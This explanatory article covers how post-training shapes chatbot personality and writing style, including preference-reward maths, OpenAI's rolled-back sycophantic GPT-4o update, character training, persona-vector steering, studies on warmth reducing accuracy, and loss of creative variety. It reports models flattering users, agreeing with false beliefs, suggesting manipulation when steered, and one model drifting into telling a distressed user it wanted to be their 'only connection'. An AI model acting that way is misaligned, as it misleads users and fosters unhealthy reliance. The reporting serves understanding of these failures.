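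P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If 62 per cent of raters prefer the warm reply, the reward model should score it about 0.5 higher than the alternative. The raters may have liked the sympathy, the advice or simply the length, but the training data doesn't include their reasons, so the score reflects whatever they tended to choose.

The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this would push the model towards anything the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They look for the model π that maximises

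E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply and π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The number β sets how heavily this penalty counts. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the penalty also helps to keep the model's replies varied.

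The best possible model has a simple form:

π*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β), and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This model, π*, maximises the objective because the objective for a single prompt equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) credits the formula to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. The formula is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

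### How a small preference becomes a habit

Suppose the starting model answers the panicking user warmly half the time and tersely the other half. The warm reply scores 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a warm reply by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148, so the model now answers warmly 99.3 per cent of the time. If the terse reply scores 0.5 higher instead, that small difference makes the same starting model answer tersely 99.3 per cent of the time.

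A lead of 0.5 means that 38 per cent of the raters in this example preferred the terse reply, yet the trained model gives it less than 1 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the model would give the warm reply 62 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. An update can therefore please most people and still remove something that a large minority liked.

The result also depends on the starting model. If that model was warm only 1 per cent of the time, the same reward would raise that to about 60 per cent. If the starting model would never give a particular reply, no reward can make the trained model give it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those the starting model could already produce.

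Real training is messier. A model can write a huge number of replies to any prompt, and two replies seldom differ only in warmth. Rewards also depend on the prompt, so a model can learn to be warm with a nervous speaker and terse with a programmer if raters prefer those replies. The training algorithm works from samples and only approximates the formula. Companies also combine several rewards, and changing their balance can change the model's personality.

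### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

This seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The release note described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI later said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had developed several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the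 changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model could learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.3 above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 0.4 above the candid one. If the main signal makes up 70 per cent of the reward and feedback 30 per cent, the candid reply leads by 0.09. With β at 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either reply before training then flatters 29 per cent of the time. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply leads by 0.05 and the model flatters 62 per cent of the time.

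OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two post-mortems, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. People can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading a reply that encourages them to quit their job, but they may not know for months whether the advice was good. Neither post-mortem measures how much each change contributed, so the feedback buttons are a plausible but unproven cause of the sycophancy.

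OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good. Its automatic evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. A/B tests are badly suited to catching flattery because people often enjoy it.

Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its test results were good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

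OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and it began to undo the update.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even if they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also considered an "alpha" stage in which volunteers could try some models early, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected subtle effects, but it promised to explain even subtle updates in future.

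The episode gives some support to users who say that a new version feels wrong but can't prove it. OpenAI's testers had the same feeling and were right about the problem, while the measurements did not detect it. But the company did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Choosing a character on purpose

Companies also write down the character they want. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024 and revised many times since. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when a user sees it as a companion. The same revision extended the advice on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. In those cases, the model should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing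 false ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

GPT-4o's admirers therefore miss some traits that OpenAI now tries to avoid, so a successor that followed the Model Spec perfectly would still disappoint them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the traits and values the company wants the model to have. According to Lambert, staff called a recent version the "soul document". Amanda Askell, who leads research on Claude's character, has said that Anthropic uses it as a guide in supervised training. But a document has no effect unless a company trains its model to follow it, and Lambert notes that outsiders don't know how much effort each company puts into this. Models could therefore differ greatly depending on both the quality of the document and how much effort the company puts into training the model to follow it.

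Anthropic first added what it calls character training with Claude 3, the generation that includes Claude Opus 3. As Askell describes it, researchers write down a trait, and the model generates user messages relevant to it. The model then writes replies and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. These rankings replace the human comparisons described above, so the process needs no human preference data. Researchers still have to judge how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

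Anthropic trained Claude 3 to have traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. This training may be partly why people grew so fond of Opus 3, but it is hard to know without a version of the model that didn't receive it.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a version of the method that anyone can inspect. They gave eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, to three small models with 4 to 8 billion weights. For each persona they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous persona, for example, includes a statement that the assistant is not afraid to tease people gently.

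A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used DPO (β = 0.1) to train the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 replies to prompts about its new character, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers also trained it on these replies and conversations.

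To measure the change, the researchers repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without naming its choice. They used GLM 4.5 Air to guess the chosen trait from each reply. From 25,000 guesses, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly a model favoured them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, so models from three different companies had come to favour much the same traits.

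The new personalities were also fairly persistent. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.95, compared with 0.79 for a version trained only on the larger model's replies. Training on material the model wrote about itself therefore seems to have helped.

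These results come from small models, and GLM 4.5 Air helped to create the personalities that it later judged. The training also affected one model's abilities more than Maiya and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They concluded that it had little effect apart from the harmful persona, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 per cent with the loving persona. It fell almost as far with a persona that tells people hard truths, so warmth is not the obvious explanation. The other two models showed no such drop with the loving persona.

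### Traits that change together

The constitutions listed only the traits the researchers wanted, but training also weakened opposing ones. Training on the loving persona, for example, made the models less inclined to be arrogant. OpenAI had a more puzzling case in June 2025, when it updated its o4-mini model to improve the length of its replies. It withdrew the update within a week because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. OpenAI did not explain how the flags were connected to the change in length.

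Researchers can use persona vectors to look for such links inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer of calculation produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer questions under instructions that brought out a trait, such as flattery, and then under instructions that suppressed it. They averaged the activations for each set of replies and subtracted the second average from the first. The resulting persona vector *v* is the direction in which the activations move when the trait appears.

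Adding α × *v* to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In Lambert's example using a vector for evil, the model gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5 and suggests manipulation and deception at α = 1.5. Developers can also use the vectors to predict how strongly a trait will appear before the model replies, or to find training examples that would shift its personality in unwanted ways.

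Traits can affect each other when their vectors point in similar directions. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving the model by 1 along the first also moves it by 0.6 along the second. If the cosine similarity is 0, the second trait doesn't change.

Researchers have found both strong and weak links between personality traits in models. *PERSONA* (2026) tested ten personality vectors and found that most were nearly independent, apart from opposites such as outgoing and solitary. Nervous and careless were also linked, perhaps because writers often describe anxious people as distracted. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that agreeableness and openness were related. Forcing all the vectors in that study to be independent made them affect the model much less, so some of the overlap may be part of how the model represents these traits.

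Post-training probably strengthens or weakens existing tendencies more than it creates new ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from models still in pretraining and found that the vectors remained useful for steering the models throughout later stages of training.

A model's personality can also drift during a conversation, even though its weights stay the same. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model's activations are from those of its usual assistant persona. In an example that Lambert retells, a simulated user in distress confided in a model over many turns, and the model gradually moved away from that persona, eventually telling the user that it wanted to be their "only connection". The researchers reduced this drift by shifting the activations back whenever they left a normal range. Character training sets a model's default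 behavior, but that behavior may not last through the long, emotional conversations at issue in the GPT-4o lawsuits.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

Many people miss GPT-4o's warmth, so it matters whether a company can add warmth without making a model worse in other ways. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that warmth training made models substantially less reliable. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

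The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Human raters judged the trained models to be warmer.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increase averaged 7.4 points, but rose to 11.9 when users said they were sad and 11 when they stated a false belief. In one example, a user feeling down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The abstract gives increases of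 10 to 30 points, well above the averages.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so something about the warm style, rather than the conversations or the extra training, seems to have caused the errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for this reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

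In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the conversations were the main cause of the decline after all. They trained three models with about 8 billion weights each on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On average, training on the original replies lowered the models' scores by 7 points on common misconceptions, 7 on general knowledge and 5 on medical questions. Training on the warm replies lowered them by 6, 7 and 5, so warmth made no clear difference.

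Both studies could be right about the models they tested. Small models may lose more ability when trained on new material, and the only model in the earlier study to lose general knowledge was the smallest. Ibrahim and colleagues tried the cold style only on larger models. The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which give a model little opportunity to soften an unwelcome truth.

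The second experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that training for warmth can still lower a model's scores. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the tests. One version of the examples used warm replies throughout, while an adaptive version was direct about mathematics, professional about medicine and warm about emotional problems. Training on the warm version changed most scores by only a few points. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. The adaptive version did better on this test in all three, and in one it beat the original model by 20 points.

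*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another way to train for warmth. The method made four models warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. The paper suggests that ordinary warmth training weakens safety when the vectors for warmth and compliance point in similar directions. But in two of the models, the vectors were barely aligned to begin with, so this can't be the whole explanation.

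All these experiments relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, but companies also use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Shi and colleagues tried using reinforcement learning to increase empathy once, on one small model. The model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. On this evidence, a company can probably make a model warmer without making it much less accurate, but it has to train for both warmth and accuracy and test the model on emotional conversations as well as exam questions.

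### Changes of tone that OpenAI announced

Since it first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI has repeatedly adjusted the manner of the models that most people use.

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer, and better at following instructions |
| 10 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded, with the most important information first |
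| 3 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies |
| 6 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused replies, and corrections where agreement wouldn't help |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) says users had asked for a model that was enjoyable to talk to as well as clever. Three months later, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more measured. Its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that benchmarks don't always detect problems with tone and conversational flow, and that the update directly reflects user feedback. OpenAI does not always say whether a change of tone involved new weights, and at least one such change, in January 2026, was only a new system prompt.

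The August update is the best documented. OpenAI illustrated it with a user who asks whether they can cycle to a San Francisco beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant replied with a list about rain, wind and temperature, then warned about coastal mist and an official notice of high surf and rip currents. GPT-5.6 Sol said the user would probably stay dry and suggested a light layer against the wind. OpenAI prefers the second answer because it keeps only the details the rider needs. Most riders would probably agree, but the second answer leaves out the surf and rip current warning, which would matter to anyone planning to swim.

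OpenAI also reported that responses with at least one factual error were 68 per cent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, in an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions. Shorter answers may account for some of the improvement. If each claim in an answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has an 18 per cent chance of containing an error, and an answer with four claims has an 8 per cent chance. Cutting the number of claims from ten to four would therefore more than halve the error rate per answer without making the model more accurate about any single claim. OpenAI did not say how long the answers in its test were.

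These changes probably most help people who ask quick factual questions or who need to be corrected about something important, such as the dose of a medicine. People who like to think aloud, or who want a long, sympathetic reply after a bad day, may find the same model curt.

The August update also brought the tone of quick replies closer to that of slower, more careful ones. OpenAI presents this as greater consistency, but it leaves less choice for people who used to switch between the two because they preferred one tone. The company kept the earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its Work and Codex products, so for a time two versions with different styles shared a name.

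OpenAI acknowledged after the April 2025 episode that no single default could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. By August 2026, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users. Its personality settings let them adjust the default, but the training behind that default still has to average over users' different preferences.

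## Does post-training make a model's writing less creative?

Post-training usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. That doesn't make each answer worse, and people who judge one story or poem at a time often prefer the post-trained model's writing.

Someone who calls a new model less creative could mean that its answers have less variety or that each one is less enjoyable to read. A parent who wants one bedtime story only needs it to be good, but a teacher whose thirty pupils ask the same chatbot for a story idea also needs variety. So does a novelist who asks ten times for an ending and keeps getting the same one in different words.

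### How alike are the answers?

Researchers usually measure variety by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating the cosine similarity between pairs of answers. Identical answers score 1, and answers about unrelated subjects score close to 0.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

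A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret, because two different metaphors about time still share a subject and a format. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison with answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so much of the measured sameness comes from answering the same question. Some of it is real, however, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected answers from people, so these experiments can't show how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

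The two teams also disagree about metaphors. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to "Write a metaphor about time" formed two main groups, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same prompt to 15 more recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers used a river. The weaver came fourth, behind the river, a sculptor and a pickpocket. Many of the rarer images came from answers that offered several metaphors. Of the answers that gave only one, 85 per cent used the river.

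This is good evidence against the two groups, but one cliché is no more useful than two to a writer who wants a fresh image. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

### A taste for the familiar

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the people who rate replies are partly responsible. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters have even a slight preference of this kind, the reward model will learn it. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward, leaving aside random noise, as

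*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*ₜ(*x*, *y*) + α log π₀(*y*|*x*)

where *r*ₜ is how good the reply really is, π₀ is its probability under the base model, which stands for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. The previous section gave a formula for the best possible model, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β). The bias contributes exp(α log π₀ / β) to that factor, which equals π₀ to the power α/β. Together with the π₀ already in the formula, this gives

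π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*ₜ(*x*, *y*) / β)

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then just raises their starting probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them to sum to 1.

Suppose a story has four equally good endings, which the starting model gives 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the four probabilities and rescaling them to total 100 per cent gives 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent. The chance that two people who ask for an ending get the same one rises from 30 to 49 per cent. The rarest ending falls from 10 to 1 per cent, although it is as good as the others.

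Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings of 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. These figures can't be used to calculate the power for any actual chatbot, because they are based on the average probability per token rather than the probability of a whole reply, and because β varies between companies. Some of the effect may not be bias, since typical text is often clearer and raters are supposed to reward clarity.

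The theory can't explain all of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems, and measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity between continuations. Variety fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference training. The theory predicts the second drop, but the first was larger. At that stage the model had been trained to copy example replies and had not yet learned from any comparisons.

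Preference data may also do more than amplify what a base model already favours. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote three stories from the opening "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman called Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced such recurring names, settings and professions to preference data rather than pretraining text. If so, Elara recurs partly because of the stories that developers showed to raters, and not only because of the raters' taste.

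### Which stage of training removes the variety?

In 2023 Kirk and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in models' outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. Researchers can now follow the change in more detail with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the weights after each stage of training.

For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras generated 16 replies to each prompt with 13 versions of the 7-billion-weight model. One of their measures, the Vendi score, estimates how many truly different replies a set contains. It ranges from 1, when all 16 replies are identical, to 16, when they are completely unrelated. On story prompts, the base model scored 6.9 and the finished post-trained models scored about 2.6.

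The table shows how much of the base model's variety each training stage removed or restored, measured by average difference in meaning across 15 tasks. Think is a reasoning model, Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
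| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while training on about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's weights after that stage, then trained on examples from more sources and regained some of the lost variety. The choice of examples therefore seems to have a large effect on variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this, finding that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

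Post-training reduces variety in a model's ideas more than in its wording. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A writer who keeps regenerating a story may mostly get the same few stories in different words.

Some of the variety that post-training removes is not worth keeping. A base model can drift off the subject or produce nonsense, and most of these measures count that as variety. If it produces ten different stories and only two are readable, a writer may be better off with a post-trained model that produces four readable ones. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which found that preference-trained models had more variety when only high-quality answers were counted.

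### Flatter fiction

Li and colleagues took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. They gave four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the first 40 to 90 per cent of each story and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written.

On the *New Yorker* stories, post-training made the model move between topics more evenly. Human writers tend to stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump. This unevenness measured 8 per cent below the human level in the base model and 22 per cent below it after post-training. The base model's style varied from story to story six times as much as the human writers' did, and after post-training it varied about half as much as theirs.

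After post-training, the model's style also depended much less on the story it was continuing. The human-written *New Yorker* stories differ greatly in style from the other two groups, by up to 0.61 on Li and colleagues' scale, but the largest difference between groups in the post-trained model's continuations was 0.01. The model continued literary and amateur stories in almost the same voice. This is probably the study's most worrying result for people who use chatbots to write literary fiction.

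The base model received only the story, while the others received it in a chat format with an instruction. This may explain some of the change, because Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat formatting can itself reduce variety, including in story completion.

Li and colleagues also argue that post-training makes stories less emotional, but their figures on this point are less convincing. They used a classifier to estimate the share of sentences expressing various emotions in the *New Yorker* stories and their continuations.

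| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

They consider whether training works like a good editor who cuts melodrama. They reject this idea partly because, they say, the finished model is further from human writing than the base model was. But the table shows that the finished model is closer to human writing on conflict and on surprise or curiosity, and that the two models are equally far from it on neutral sentences. In three other model families, conflict, surprise and curiosity made up 55 to 68 per cent of the base models' sentences and 33 to 39 per cent of the post-trained models', compared with 41 per cent in human writing. So post-training mutes emotion, but the base models exaggerated it, and an editor might have asked for much the same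 cuts.

Nobody asked readers whether the continuations felt flat. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about quality.

### What readers prefer

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two post-trained versions. They held separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference on four topics, with five poems from each model in every contest.

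The base model produced the most original poem on all four topics. The post-trained models produced the most pleasant poem on all four and the preferred poem on three. Preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). For example, one of the base model's poems about coffee ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while a post-trained model's begins "Rich aroma fills the air". The first is more surprising, but people might understandably prefer the second.

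This study was small, with 60 poems and 720 comparisons, but it suggests why training on people's preferences could make poems pleasant at the expense of originality. That is close to what the typicality theory predicts.

In a larger experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, also preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini is itself post-trained, so it may favour their style.

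*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared stories that a chain of human writers revised in turn with stories that only AI wrote and revised. The 227 human raters found the AI stories more creative on average, but the human stories were much more varied. Themes also changed less across revisions in the AI stories than in the human ones. Raters apparently found individual AI stories creative even though the AI stories were similar to one another.

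*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with passages by writers who had master's degrees in creative writing. The passages imitated 50 award-winning authors and were up to 450 words long. When the researchers fine-tuned AI on an individual author's work, both expert and general readers preferred its passages to the human writers', without knowing which were which. General readers did so by a wider margin. AI detectors flagged 3 per cent of the passages from the fine-tuned models, compared with 97 per cent of those from models that had only received instructions and examples in the prompt.

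This is strong evidence that further training can change the familiar chatbot style, at least in passages about a page long. It doesn't show that the same models write well without that training, or that they can keep up the quality for a whole novel. A model trained to imitate one author may also produce writing with very little variety, though that hardly matters to someone who wants that author's voice.

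Creative-writing benchmarks are less informative than these studies. They usually score one piece at a time, so a model could rank first while giving everyone the same story. The judge is often another language model, and Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two similarly good answers was better. Such disagreements are common when people judge fiction. Chen (2026) compares Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in *The Best AI for Writing in 2026* and describes progress in writing as "far less linear" than in coding and mathematics. This fits many users' impressions, but it is hard to separate the quality of a model's prose from the reviewer's taste.

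### Do code and mathematics spoil the prose?

In November 2026, Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator appealed for companies that could build models that write better. He said that models had become worse at writing as they improved at coding and mathematics, and that the rewards that make them good at code "actively flatten voice and style" (quoted in Fogarty, 2026, *Is AI getting worse at writing?*). He offered no data, and he was looking for companies to invest in.

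Training a model to code could also change how it writes stories, because the same weights produce both. In reinforcement learning for code, a program can run the model's answer and reward it if the tests pass, but this reward takes no account of the model's stories. OpenAI's withdrawn o4-mini update shows that training can have unexpected side effects. Learning to reason might also encourage a model to plan every story in the same way. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think skip its reasoning, its stories became slightly more varied, with a rise of 0.046 on a scale where post-training had lowered its variety from 0.54 to 0.20.

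Training a model on code may not make its writing less creative. A reward that applies only to code does not directly favour one story ending over another. Developers can also use the KL penalty, or include prompts unrelated to code, to preserve the model's other behaviour.

The experiments mostly support the doubters. The Olmo model that Li and colleagues studied finished its training with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which did not change how even its topic changes were and barely affected its style. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on story prompts, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, so this training did little to narrow or improve their fiction. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that training on checkable tasks made models' reasoning more uniform, but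 that does not necessarily make their stories more predictable.

However, these models are small compared with those of the leading companies, and their reinforcement learning used only about 105,000 prompts. Companies may train far longer on code, and side effects too small to notice in Olmo could then become large. There is therefore fairly good evidence that this kind of training needn't harm prose, but only weak evidence about whether it has harmed the prose of ChatGPT or Claude.

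A less direct version of Friedman's explanation seems more likely. He says the big labs will always put coding ahead of style if they have to choose. A company that cares most about code may choose its examples, raters and tests to improve code, and may not notice if the model's fiction gets duller. Think lost variety mainly because it was trained on millions of worked examples written by two models, so teaching a model to reason can reduce its variety even if reinforcement learning does no damage.

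### Training for variety

If raters' taste for familiar text makes a model's writing less varied, developers can compensate by rewarding unusual text. They could add a bonus of −*b* × log π₀(*y*|*x*), which is larger for less likely replies. The power in the typicality formula then becomes 1 + (α − *b*)/β. When *b* equals α, the power is 1, and the four endings in the earlier example return to 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. When *b* equals α + β, the power is 0, and every ending gets 25 per cent. Developers also need a good measure of quality, because a very large bonus would favour nonsense, most of which is unlikely.

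Diverse preference optimisation, or DivPO, deals with this by selecting which replies to compare in training. Developers might collect ten stories about a lighthouse keeper and find that six good ones and two bad ones end with a storm, while another good one ends with the keeper selling the lamp. They would train the model to prefer the lamp story to one of the bad storm stories. This teaches the model to write replies that are both unusual and good, because a bad story is never preferred just for being unusual.

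Chung and colleagues (2025) modified DPO to give more weight to replies that differed from the other replies to the same prompt. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other methods: CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid answers.

*CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports that its version of instruction training made stories more varied in most of the model families it tried. In three models, from 8 to 32 billion weights, it also got the highest score for writing quality from a reward model. This suggests that developers don't always have to give up quality to get variety. But automatic scores are a poor substitute for readers' judgments, particularly when the problem may have started with the kind of writing that reward models score highly.

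Li and colleagues suggest training separate reward models for different kinds of fiction, or collecting preferences from people who like literary writing, but they haven't tested either idea. Both seem sensible, since a rater who wants a clear email and a rater who reads experimental novels would probably give a single reward model conflicting feedback.

Companies may have little commercial reason to use any of this. A user who sees one story can't tell that thousands of other people got almost the same one, so a thumbs-up button or an A/B test will rarely detect a lack of variety. Variety is also unwelcome in some answers, such as the correct dose of a medicine, so a company would have to encourage it in fiction without encouraging it everywhere. Users can get some variety back without new training by asking for several answers in one prompt.

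### Do newer models write worse?

Most of the experiments above compare base models with post-trained ones. They don't show whether GPT-5 writes worse than GPT-4o, because OpenAI post-trained both. People who miss GPT-4o's stories miss the product of one style of post-training, and may well have disliked its base model.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about change over time in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, asking each for unusual uses of ten everyday objects and giving it the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. They then compared answers from models of about the same age made by different companies, measuring the distance between answers as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among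 the newest. For the broader *Artificial Hivemind* prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both trends held in all 1,000 repetitions with different selections of models.

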